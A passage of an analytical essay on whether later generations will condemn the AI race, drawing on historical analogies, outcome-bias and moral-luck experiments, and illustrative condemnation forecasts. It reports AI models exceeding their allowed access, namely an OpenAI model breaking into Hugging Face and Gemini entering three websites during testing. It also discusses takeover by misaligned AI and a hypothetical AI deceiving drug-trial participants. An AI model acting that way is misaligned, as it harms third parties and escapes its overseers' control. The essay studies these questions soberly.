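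But the biologists stopped their work and resumed it under rules that regulators loosened as evidence of safety accumulated, whereas the AI companies have asked for limits and kept building. Stopping was easier for the biologists because no large industry depended on them. The precautions also did not ruin the industry that followed. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules on recombinant DNA around Boston helped commercial biotechnology operate there. The case is a reason not to trust every alarm, but it is a poor precedent for racing ahead despite one.

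It is also hard to say what the pause achieved. People sometimes cite Asilomar as a case of scientists foreseeing a danger and preventing it. MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) announced a study by the researcher Katja Grace to check whether that is true and what it might teach people about AI. If the germs were never dangerous, the pause was prudent but did not protect anyone.

### The Large Hadron Collider

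In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that collides protons at very high energies. They feared that it might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. The court dismissed the case, and the collider started up that September. The disaster they feared did not happen, and most people who remember the alarm treat it as a joke.

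Nobody asked the world's permission to run the collider, so a lack of consent does not by itself lead to condemnation. But its physicists had a very good argument that it was safe. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider could produce. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay, so the physicists also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Since old stars of both kinds still exist, such black holes either do not form or do no harm.

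Collisions like those in the collider had, in effect, already happened many times in nature. AI companies can't reassure people in the same way, because they know of no planet that has survived the arrival of superintelligence.

### The year 2000 bug

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers could not tell 2000 from 1900. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) recalls fears that power and water would fail at midnight on December 31, 1999, and that bank records would disappear. In the first hour of the new year, the most serious fault reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

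People still disagree about why the Y2K bug caused so little disruption. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the United States had spent $100 billion on the problem, and judged the spending necessary. But the committee was partly judging its own work, and it admitted that the calm in other countries was "somewhat surprising".

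The Australian economist John Quiggin doubted the danger in print before 2000 arrived, and *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) argues that most of the money was wasted. Eastern Europe did little or nothing about the bug, and Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, but neither suffered serious failures. Many organizations also started their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consulting firm Gartner expected 35% of all failures in 1999 and only 10% on New Year's Day 2000. Quiggin says that when no critical system failed in 1999, governments could have concluded that most systems needed repairing only if they broke.

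The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that software companies sent out repairs worldwide, so countries that did nothing benefited from other countries' work. That would explain why standard products kept working, but a patch from an American company could not have repaired a program that an Italian ministry had written for itself. Some countries avoided trouble by setting their computers' clocks back. Quiggin is probably right that the richest countries spent too much, but that doesn't mean they should have known this from the start. In early 1999, experts still expected 2 to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. Only tests in the last months of the year brought the estimate down to 0.001%.

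In a 2000 survey, 63% of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers called the Y2K scare mostly hype, though the question had not been settled. Even if they were right, waiting for something to break was sensible only because programmers could fix a payroll system in an afternoon, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would have no chance to recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligence.

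### What an analogy can do

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for ideas about governing AI. Critics of this approach point out that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect, and developed mostly by private companies. Hatz answers that researchers can learn from these differences too, for example by finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

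After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This history makes it easier to see why Beijing disliked Amodei's September plan, which would also have kept China behind. The parallel between the two plans holds even if AI turns out to be nothing like a bomb.

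The comparisons support a prediction of condemnation only if the AI race shares the features that made people condemn the earlier practices. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) warned that historical analogies "risk mistaken parallels", especially for a technology without clear precedent. Nuclear weapons, for instance, developed out of lethal explosives, whereas superintelligence would develop out of fairly harmless chat assistants. This contrast was stronger in December 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

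### The cases side by side

| | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | The AI race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm visible at the time | Deaths of factory workers; harm to the public took decades to show | Lung cancer, with strong evidence by 1950 | Burns and sickness near some tests; cancers farther away that nobody could trace | Break-ins and other small incidents |
| Concealment | Makers denied the danger and paid for most of the research | Makers deceived the public for about fifty years | Officials played down fallout | Builders announce the danger, but reporting of incidents is patchy |
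| Alternatives | Other antiknock fuels, at a higher price | Quitting; a less harmful cigarette that never went on sale | Underground tests, or fewer tests | A joint slowdown, if rivals would agree; narrower AI systems |
| Consent | None | Partial for smokers, whom the makers misled; none for people around them | None for people downwind | None |
| Benefits | Cheaper fuel that did not knock | Smokers' enjoyment | Better weapons, and perhaps deterrence | Useful tools now; possibly great medical advances later |
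| Pressure from rivals | Commercial | Commercial | Military | Commercial and military |
| Pace of harm | Gradual | Gradual | Sudden nearby, gradual elsewhere | Small so far; critics fear a sudden and permanent catastrophe |

Neither a lack of public consent nor pressure from rivals separates practices that people condemn from those they don't. The AI race is much like the other three in both respects, but the collider's builders also had no consent from the public, and biologists competed to publish first.

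The three older practices all hurt people who could be seen or counted, and in each case somebody misled the public about the harm. The AI race differs on both points. The comparison cannot settle whether AI will do great harm, so anyone who predicts condemnation because of such harm is assuming the point in dispute.

Later generations might judge the race less harshly than leaded gasoline because of AI's possible benefits, or more harshly because of its possible harms. Even a very successful leaded gasoline could only have saved drivers some money, so later generations were never likely to think it worthwhile. They might think the race was worthwhile if it led to a cure for cancer. But an AI catastrophe might be irreversible, unlike leaded gasoline. This makes the race more dangerous than the older practices, but it also makes those practices a weaker guide to how people will judge it.

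### Appiah's three signs

In September 2010 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asked in *The Washington Post* what future generations would condemn us for. Appiah admitted that it can be hard to tell at the time whether a movement will end up like abolition, which now seems plainly right, or like Prohibition, which seems misguided, as GOOD's *What's the Present-Day Equivalent of Slavery?* notes. But The Capital Times' *How the Future Will Judge Our Moral Failings* (2010), a reprint of the essay, gives three signs that a practice is heading for condemnation:

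- People have already heard the arguments against it.
- Its defenders tend not to give moral reasons for it, and instead appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity.
- Its supporters avoid facts that would force them to face what they are part of.

People have heard the arguments against the AI race. Kraus lists well-known books on the danger going back to Bostrom's in 2014, and the heads of the AI companies now make some of the arguments. But people had also heard the arguments against recombinant DNA and the collider, so this is weak evidence that later generations will condemn the race.

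People in the race often plead necessity, as in Bessent's remark about China and Amodei's view that a halt is infeasible. Their defenders would reply that they have moral reasons too, since AI could cure diseases and keep dictators from dominating the world. But slaveholders also gave moral reasons, as when Senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good" in 1837. So it matters what the reasons support, and most builders justify their speed by the race defence, not by the hope of cures. Andreessen is an exception, because he thinks delay itself kills people. Appiah's sign therefore fits the executives who ask for limits better than it fits the investor who opposes them.

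The older cases differ most clearly in whether the people involved avoided the facts. Kehoe's laboratory and the cigarette makers worked hard not to learn, or not to admit, what their products did. The biologists stopped work to study the risks, and the collider's physicists checked for them. The AI builders also look for danger, and Anthropic has published some unflattering results. But they find reasons to worry, tell everyone, and carry on, which has no close precedent in the older cases.

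Appiah's own example was ordinary people, rather than slave traders, who ate sugar and wore cotton produced by slaves without thinking about where the goods came from. Their nearest equivalents are people who use chatbots or own shares in AI companies. Most chatbot users probably don't think about extinction while using them.

Appiah seems to have designed the signs for cruelties that are already happening. His four candidates were prisons, industrial meat, the isolation of old people, and damage to the environment. Green (2010), in *What will future generations condemn us for?*, found it curious that the signs left out needless suffering, and guessed that Appiah took it for granted. First Things' *Moral Blind Spots* argued that Appiah had missed the key element, a denial that some group of people has full human worth. On this view, slavery was a crime against human dignity, which is why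 horror at it keeps growing while the passion for Prohibition died out.

Treating some people as less than human cannot be the only reason later generations condemn what earlier ones did. People condemn the makers of leaded gasoline, who did not single out a group in that way. Later generations could therefore condemn the AI companies too, even though nobody builds AI because they think some people don't matter.

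Environmental damage is the candidate most like the AI race, because much of the harm will fall on people who are not yet born. But Appiah pointed to environmental damage that anyone could already see, including a man-made desert in southern Russia. If the race kills or harms very many people but leaves a society able to judge it, the signs will fit it well. If there is no catastrophe, later generations will be judging a risk that never led to disaster, and Appiah gives no example of a practice that people came to condemn for such a risk.

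## How much outcomes change blame

Psychologists have tested how people judge a risk that did no harm by giving them the same story with different endings. People reliably judge the risk more harshly when the story ends badly, though the effect shrinks when they see both endings together.

### Rating a decision by its result

Outcome bias means rating a decision as worse because it happened to turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to judge a series of medical decisions. In one, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students knew everything the physician had known, and they rated the decision itself on a scale from −3 (incorrect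 and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died.

Each student read both versions, spaced some distance apart, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the effect. The researchers afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias.

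One could still suspect that the physician had known something extra, so in another experiment 40 people judged gamblers whose results depended on a fair roulette wheel. One man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people online and showed each person only one ending. The average rating of the decision was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The effect also appeared among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count, but most of the 692 thought they should.

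In half of the stories, the patient had chosen the operation himself. When it worked, people rated his choice and the physician's almost equally (1.76 and 1.81). When it failed, they gave the patient 0.90 and the physician 0.45. They judged risking another person's life more harshly than risking one's own, but only when the operation failed. This is one story about one operation, but it suggests that if AI turns out well, later generations may not much mind that nobody asked their ancestors' permission.

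### The drawbridge in Duluth

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event has happened, how likely it looked beforehand. It matters a lot in court, where juries have to decide whether someone should have foreseen an accident that the jurors know happened.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played a half-hour recording with slides to 76 Stanford students. Some acted as a planning committee in the city of Duluth, deciding whether to pay an operator to watch a new drawbridge in winter, when ice or debris might collect under it and cause a flood. The others heard the same evidence presented as a trial, in which the city had not hired an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the river had flooded a bakery.

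Both groups used a rule that comes from the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the city needed an operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above

100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10%.

Only 6 of the 25 committee members (24%) would have hired the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) held the city responsible for not doing so. The judge warned roughly half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently, but this had no measurable effect.

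The study was small, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame more than a planning meeting does. Jurors who held the city responsible gave only slightly higher odds of a flood than committee members who wanted an operator, so some jurors may have decided who was at fault and then chosen a number to match. Even so, most jurors thought the city had been negligent to skip a precaution that three-quarters of the committee members considered a waste of money. After an AI catastrophe, a pause that legislators now call too expensive would probably look like an obvious duty, even if they had weighed it honestly.

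### When a result is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that when we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was bad. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that American courts have never worked out systematically when to use such evidence.

A clue of this kind is much stronger after a disaster than after a success. Suppose a future historian cannot tell whether the AI companies were running a 1% or a 20% risk of catastrophe, and begins by thinking the two equally likely. If a catastrophe happened, the chance that the risk was really 20% rises to

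(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 95%.

If no catastrophe happened, the chance falls only to

(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 45%.

A catastrophe would nearly settle whether the companies deserve blame, while a success would hardly change a historian's mind. So it would be fair to think worse of the companies after a catastrophe, but a mistake to clear them because nothing went wrong.

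### Seeing both endings at once

People usually see only one outcome of a choice. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery studied what people think when they see two. In their story, two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna returns to find that her son has drowned, while Beth finds hers standing where she left him.

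People who read only one of the stories judged Anna more harshly. But when 95 people read both, 87% blamed the two mothers equally and 89% thought their actions equally wrong. Only 64% would have punished them equally.

To find out why a single ending has such an effect, Kneer and Machery asked another 566 people how likely an accident had been. Those who read about the drowning said 59% on average, and those who read that the boy was safe said 47%. The first group thought the danger had been greater, and so they thought Anna was more negligent for not noticing it, but they did not think she had known more than Beth.

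Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, followed this up in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In the main story a strawberry farmer, Ms. Russel, spends money meant for flood barriers on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings. The river either stays low or floods at night and kills a worker and two children. People blamed Ms. Russel more when the river flooded, entirely because they then thought a flood had been more likely and she had therefore been more negligent. The flood affected punishment mostly directly, not through these judgments. Nobes et al. (2023) also found that people blame someone more after a worse outcome mainly because they think that person was more negligent, and discussed whether this is a bias or a reasonable change of mind.

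Kneer and Skoczeń then tried to correct the effect. Asking people to estimate the risk before they heard the ending helped only a little. Telling them that an expert had testified to a 5% chance of a flood worked better. People then no longer thought Ms. Russel significantly more negligent when the river flooded, and the gap in blame fell by about half.

The AI companies' published estimates could have the same effect as that expert's. If Hubinger's 10% is still on record, people will find it harder to tell themselves that the risk was tiny or that disaster was certain all along. But Hubinger is one of many experts, and they disagree widely. Even in the experiment, which had one expert and one number, more than half of the participants rated the chance of a flood above 5%.

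### Harmless wrongs and near misses

Ms. Russel made an honest misjudgment, and people might be less forgiving of someone who behaved badly and got away with it. In *No harm, no foul*, Gino, Moore and Bazerman reported six studies in which people condemned the same ethically questionable behavior more when it ended badly, even if only by chance. According to Kneer and Machery, the effect was weaker in people the researchers had first encouraged to think slowly and analytically.

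These results should be treated with some caution. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025 after accusations of research fraud (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). In *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, Byrne (2025) quotes her as saying that she "did not commit any academic misconduct". The first public accusations concerned other papers, but Li and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce one study from a related paper by Gino in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*. Kneer and Machery's bath story is more reliable evidence of how people judge harmless negligence. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read only about Beth still rated the wrongness of her action 5.2, compared with 6.0 for Anna's. Beth's good luck reduced people's disapproval but left most of it in place.

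Organizations seem to be more forgiving of their own near misses, in which chance helped to prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. In later experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure.

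*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful. The break-in at Hugging Face could be described either way, since it did little damage but alarmed Amodei.

### Williams and Nagel on moral luck

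The experiments describe how people assign blame, but philosophers disagree about how people should assign it. In a pair of 1976 papers, Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named the subject moral luck, meaning the apparent dependence of moral blame or credit on things outside a person's control.

Nagel argues that we constantly break a principle most people accept, that we should not blame people for what they could not control. A driver who neglected to have the brakes checked has little to feel guilty about, unless a child runs into the road and the brakes fail. Nagel also mentions Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. If Hitler had then died of a heart attack, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but few people would now know his name. Nagel thinks we cannot give up either the principle or the judgments that conflict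 with it, and he offers no solution.

Williams's example is a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. He cannot know in advance whether he will become a great artist, and Williams thinks that only success could justify his choice. Failure would count against him only if it came from his own lack of talent. If an injury on the way prevented him from painting, we would never learn whether he had been right. Williams adds that even if he succeeded, he might not be able to justify himself to the family he left.

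People who deny that outcomes change blame hold that a reckless driver who hits no one is as culpable as an equally reckless driver who kills a child. They have to explain why the driver who kills seems more culpable. One explanation is that we rarely know exactly how careless a driver was, so we treat the accident as evidence of carelessness. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that the driver who kills is to blame for more things, but not to a greater degree. That driver may also owe the family compensation, but this doesn't make them a worse person.

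Kneer and Machery think the puzzle hardly arises, because most people blame the lucky and unlucky equally when they compare them. This weakens Nagel's argument, which depends on the claim that we cannot help judging the lucky and unlucky differently. But a survey cannot settle a question in ethics, and in their experiment a sizable minority still wanted to punish Anna more than Beth. Nagel's opponents seem to have the better case on blame, while Nagel is more convincing on punishment.

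### If the builders' gamble pays off

Suppose AI companies build superintelligence, and it cures many diseases and does no great harm. People who reject moral luck would judge the builders only by what they could reasonably have known when they made their choice, so a gamble that was indefensible in 2026 would stay indefensible after the cures arrived. The hope of cures would count in the builders' favor, but only as much as was reasonable at the time. By the same rule, a careful builder would deserve no extra blame for a disaster that nobody could have foreseen.

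On Nagel's view, the lucky builders would deserve much less blame, since nobody would have died. But the driver with bad brakes was still negligent on the days when no child ran into the road, and Nagel does not deny this. Both sides can therefore agree that reckless builders would deserve some blame even if they succeeded, though they disagree about how much.

Williams's view is the most favorable to the builders, because the right kind of success might justify them. If their methods for controlling AI worked, they could say their judgment had been sound. If nothing went wrong only because superintelligence turned out to be impossible, they would be more like the painter who never reached Tahiti. People could still object that the companies had risked their lives without asking, as the painter's family could object that he had left.

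### Kennedy's odds

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb them. Kennedy instead ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Theodore Sorensen, one of his closest advisers, later wrote that Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviets going to war "somewhere between one out of three and even". After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

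A full nuclear war would have killed much of the population of both countries, and Kennedy's lower figure is more than three times Hubinger's 10%. Yet people mostly remember the crisis as his finest achievement. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 90% of Americans approved of his performance as president. That rating covers his whole presidency, and his assassination surely raises it, but such a high rating would be hard to imagine if the crisis had ended in nuclear war.

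The danger was also greater than Kennedy knew. The Soviets had short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba that they could have used against an invasion. American ships were harassing a Soviet submarine, and by one crew member's account, its captain wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo before others on board calmed him down. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had urged Kennedy to bomb the sites, attributed the peaceful ending to "plain dumb luck".

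Kennedy's reputation is weaker evidence than it looks that later generations forgive a gamble that pays off, because Khrushchev got the same peaceful result and has a much worse reputation. His colleagues removed him from power two years after the crisis, and one of their complaints was his recklessness over Cuba. People also judge the two men by how they seemed to act. Khrushchev appeared to have created the danger and then backed down, while Kennedy appeared to have responded to it with more restraint than his generals wanted. Historians who are harder on Kennedy tend to question that account, pointing out that the United States had already sponsored an invasion of Cuba in 1961 and put missiles in Turkey.

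In the race defence, the AI companies resemble Kennedy, because somebody else created the danger and they are handling it more carefully than others would. Their critics think they are more like Khrushchev, who made the world more dangerous to avoid falling behind. If the race ends well, its reputation may depend largely on which comparison people accept. Kennedy also had no clearly safe option, since leaving the missiles in Cuba carried risks too, although his defense secretary doubted that they changed the military balance much. The companies will look worse than Kennedy if historians conclude that a joint slowdown was possible.

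### From the laboratory to a later society

A student who spends half an hour judging a case about a drawbridge is in a very different position from a society looking back over fifty years. The experiments measure how people with today's values judge a stranger in a short story. Later generations may have different values, and they will have archives, historians and their own interests. For example, a person whose mother survived cancer because of AI will not be a neutral judge of the companies that built it.

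Some of these differences make hindsight worse. Later generations will see only one outcome, like the participants who read only Anna's story or only Beth's. But historians can do what the participants who read both stories did, and ask how they would have judged the same choice if it had gone the other way. So scholars will probably be less swayed by the outcome than the public.

The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. Researchers have found the effect in students and online volunteers, using stories about surgery, floods and a child's bath, so we have good reason to expect people to judge much more harshly after a catastrophe than after a success. No experiment shows how much more harshly a whole society would judge, or whether it would condemn.

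The experiments may also overstate how much blame follows a lucky escape, because participants were made to judge Beth, whom nobody would have heard of in ordinary life. Baron and Hershey note that we seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. People condemned the plutonium injections without proof of physical harm, but only after a journalist had tracked down the patients. The AI companies may have no such secret to uncover. If the race ends well, its critics will first have to persuade people that a success needs investigating.

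## Which outcomes would bring condemnation

People judge a gamble more harshly after it fails, so predicting that later generations will condemn the AI race also means predicting how it will end. Four endings cover most of the possibilities: extinction or a permanent loss of control, a catastrophe that society survives, a near miss that becomes public, and success, which here includes AI turning out to be an ordinary technology.

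Insiders who estimate the chance of "doom" don't all mean the same outcome. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Two people may both say 10% when only one of them is counting outcomes that leave survivors who could condemn the race.

### Extinction or permanent loss of control

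If AI kills everyone, no later generation will exist to condemn anybody. The American journalist Jonathan Schell raised this problem about nuclear war in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He asked of extinction, "In what court is such a crime to be judged?" and argued that even standards such as justice and the common good assume that people exist.

It is harder to explain how human extinction would wrong the people who would never be born than how it would wrong the eight billion who would die. Killing those eight billion would be wrong by the most ordinary standards we have, and we can say so now. TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’* already does, naming the people who rushed to win the race as the culprits if AI wipes out humanity.

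AI could also take power without killing everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of killing everyone. AIs that expanded their industry across the planet would kill people as a side effect, but sparing them would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources, so even slight concern for humans might be enough for the AIs to spare them. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin criticizes this estimate and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back.

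All of this is speculation, but by Greenblatt's estimates, three in four AI takeovers would leave survivors. They would have every reason to condemn the companies, but might be unable to teach their children to do the same. A society needs schools, archives and the freedom to argue to settle on a judgment, and the AI might control all of them. Greenblatt also considers it possible, though unlikely, that the AI would rewire people's brains to make them approve of it.

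### A catastrophe that society survives

Condemnation is surely most probable if terrorists use an AI model to design a disease that kills millions of people. The judges would include bereaved families, courts and legislators. They would have plenty of evidence, including the 2023 interviews cited by Häggström in which Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Hindsight would also make the disaster look more likely than it had been.

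People might not blame the race for a disaster, however. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, a Soviet court convicted six members of the plant's staff, and an international group of experts at first blamed mainly the operators. In 1992 the group gave much more weight to flaws in the reactor's design, which nobody had properly explained to the operators. AI companies could similarly blame the terrorists, or a rival with weaker safeguards. If a Chinese model were involved, many Americans would conclude that their own companies should have raced harder.

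The record might contain more damaging evidence than interviews. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls that an AI company's chief executive did not expect governments to step in until a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and regarded that as the best case. An executive who had said this could hardly claim in court that nobody foresaw the disaster.

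### A near miss that becomes public

People who escape harm in a near miss can judge it only if they hear about it. In May 2026 Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three websites during a hacking test, apparently taking them for part of the exercise. The public learned of this in September, from reports such as The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). An OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face became public much faster, and The National's *AI model escapes and hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported it in July.

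YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility for incidents like these. Most (56%) chose the company that built the AI, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the company whose systems the AI entered. Some 64% wanted AI companies to be legally liable for damage their systems cause.

That is much better evidence of whom people would blame than of how strongly they would blame them. The question assumed somebody was responsible, and it was about break-ins rather than the race. To bring lasting condemnation, a near miss would have to be far more frightening. For example, AI agents might seize a country's hospital computers and lose control of them only because an engineer happened to be working late. Even then, some people would say the safeguards had worked.

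### Success, or an ordinary technology

If AI cures diseases and does no great harm, later generations will be numerous, healthy and probably grateful. Some may blame only those who caused delay. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, they may remember the race for its accidents or the cost of its electricity, or forget it.

The winners may also write the record. In *We Need Rules for War*, in the Los Angeles Times, former US defense secretary Robert McNamara recalled the night in March 1945 when American bombers under General Curtis LeMay burned more than 83,000 civilians to death in Tokyo. LeMay told him, "If we lose the war, we'll be tried as war criminals." McNamara agreed, and asked what makes conduct immoral if you lose but not if you win.

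No court tried LeMay for war crimes. But McNamara, who had also been on the winning side, raised the charge himself almost sixty years later, so victory is more likely to delay an honest judgment than to prevent one. Successful AI companies might have more influence than LeMay did over how they are judged. If schoolchildren learn history from chatbots, the companies that train the chatbots will influence what children hear about the race.

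### A forecast with invented numbers

The chance of condemnation is the chance of each outcome multiplied by the chance that people would condemn the race if it happened, added up across all outcomes. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Outcome | Chance of the outcome | Chance of condemnation if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | 10% | 0% | 0% |
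| Survivable catastrophe | 15% | 90% | 13.5% |
| Known near miss | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Success or ordinary technology | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 27% |

Now make the race more dangerous by moving ten points from success to extinction, so that each outcome's chance is 20, 15, 15 and 50%. The total becomes

0 + 13.5% + 7.5% + 5% = 26%.

The chance of human extinction, the worst outcome, has doubled, and this has made condemnation slightly less likely. Extinction would leave no one to condemn the race, whereas a successful future would still have a few critics.

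One response is to count only the worlds that still have judges. In the original example, these make up 90% of the total, and condemnation happens in 27 ÷ 90 = 30% of them. In the more dangerous version, the share rises, as it should, to 26 ÷ 80 = 32.5%, but only because the ten points came from success, where condemnation was rare. If they come from survivable catastrophe instead, the total probability of condemnation falls to 18%, and the share among worlds with judges falls from 30% to 22.5%. Yet the race is clearly worse, because a disaster people could have recovered from has become one they can't.

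People who think extinction is likely may have less reason than sceptics to expect condemnation, because extinction would leave no one to condemn the race. Someone who gives extinction a 90% chance, survivable catastrophe 4%, and a near miss and success 3% each should put the chance of condemnation at only about 5%. A sceptic who rules out extinction and gives survivable catastrophe 2%, a near miss 18% and success 80% should put it at about 19%. The forecast therefore doesn't measure how wrong the race is.

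Schell's measure of the danger has the opposite fault. He argued that because the stake in extinction is in effect infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", we must treat a possible extinction as if it were certain. By that rule, a race with a 20% chance of killing everyone is no worse than one with a 10% chance, and neither is better than certain extinction. A sensible measure has to rate a gamble as worse when the chance of disaster is higher.

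Missing judges also distort what the remaining ones believe about the danger because, as Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark note in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) expresses the effect with two numbers, the chance *P* of a catastrophe and the chance *Q* that people survive it. Survivors who counted past catastrophes would put the risk at

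*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

In the original example, a catastrophe of either kind has a 25% chance (*P* = 0.25), and people are left to judge in 60% of those cases (*Q* = 0.6). If many civilizations ran the same race, one in six of those with people left to judge would have had a catastrophe, compared with one in four of all civilizations. The less often people survive a catastrophe, the safer the race looks to the civilizations that remain.

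### Which numbers matter most

Changing one assumption at a time in the original example gives these totals:

| Change | Chance of condemnation |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Nobody condemns a success | 21% |
| After success, condemnation has a 40% chance | 45% |
| After a near miss, it has a 20% chance | 22.5% |
| After a near miss, it has an 80% chance | 31.5% |
| After a survivable catastrophe, it has a 70% chance | 24% |
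| Ten points move from success to survivable catastrophe | 35% |

People's judgment after a success matters most because success is the most likely outcome in the example. Raising the chance of condemnation after a success by ten percentage points adds six points to the total, while the same change after a catastrophe or a near miss adds only 1.5. Condemnation would be more likely than not if its chance after a success were about 48%, or if the chance of a survivable catastrophe rose to about 44% and the chance of success fell by the same amount. Critics who call condemnation nearly certain are therefore assuming either that disaster is very likely or that people will turn against a race that went well.

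People might do that if records showed that the companies had known about a grave risk and hidden it, much as officials hid the plutonium injections. That is why the table includes a 40% chance of condemnation after success. If there is one chance in four that such records exist, the chance of condemnation after a success is

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%,

and the total is 31.5%, a much smaller rise.

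My estimate of a zero chance of condemnation after loss of control is also open to argument. If Greenblatt's split is right and the ten percentage points for loss of control are all takeovers, people survive in 7.5 of them. If those survivors were free enough to have a 90% chance of condemning the race, the total chance of condemnation would rise to about 34%. I used zero because a society ruled by the AI would probably not let them judge the race, though nobody knows how such an AI would behave.

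### Courts have the same problem

Tort law makes people pay for harm they cause, but a court cannot make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes punishing companies for near misses instead.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But suppose a jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is

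0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2 billion,

and the court would add this sum to the damages, at $20 million per victim. The company would then pay for the catastrophe that did not happen, while there was still a court to collect the money.

Weil admits that judges would resist awarding these punitive damages. Existing law generally requires malice or recklessness for them, and courts dislike punishments many times larger than the harm, while these would be 200 times the harm. Juries would also have to estimate the risk of something that had never happened, though they would know how the system had failed.

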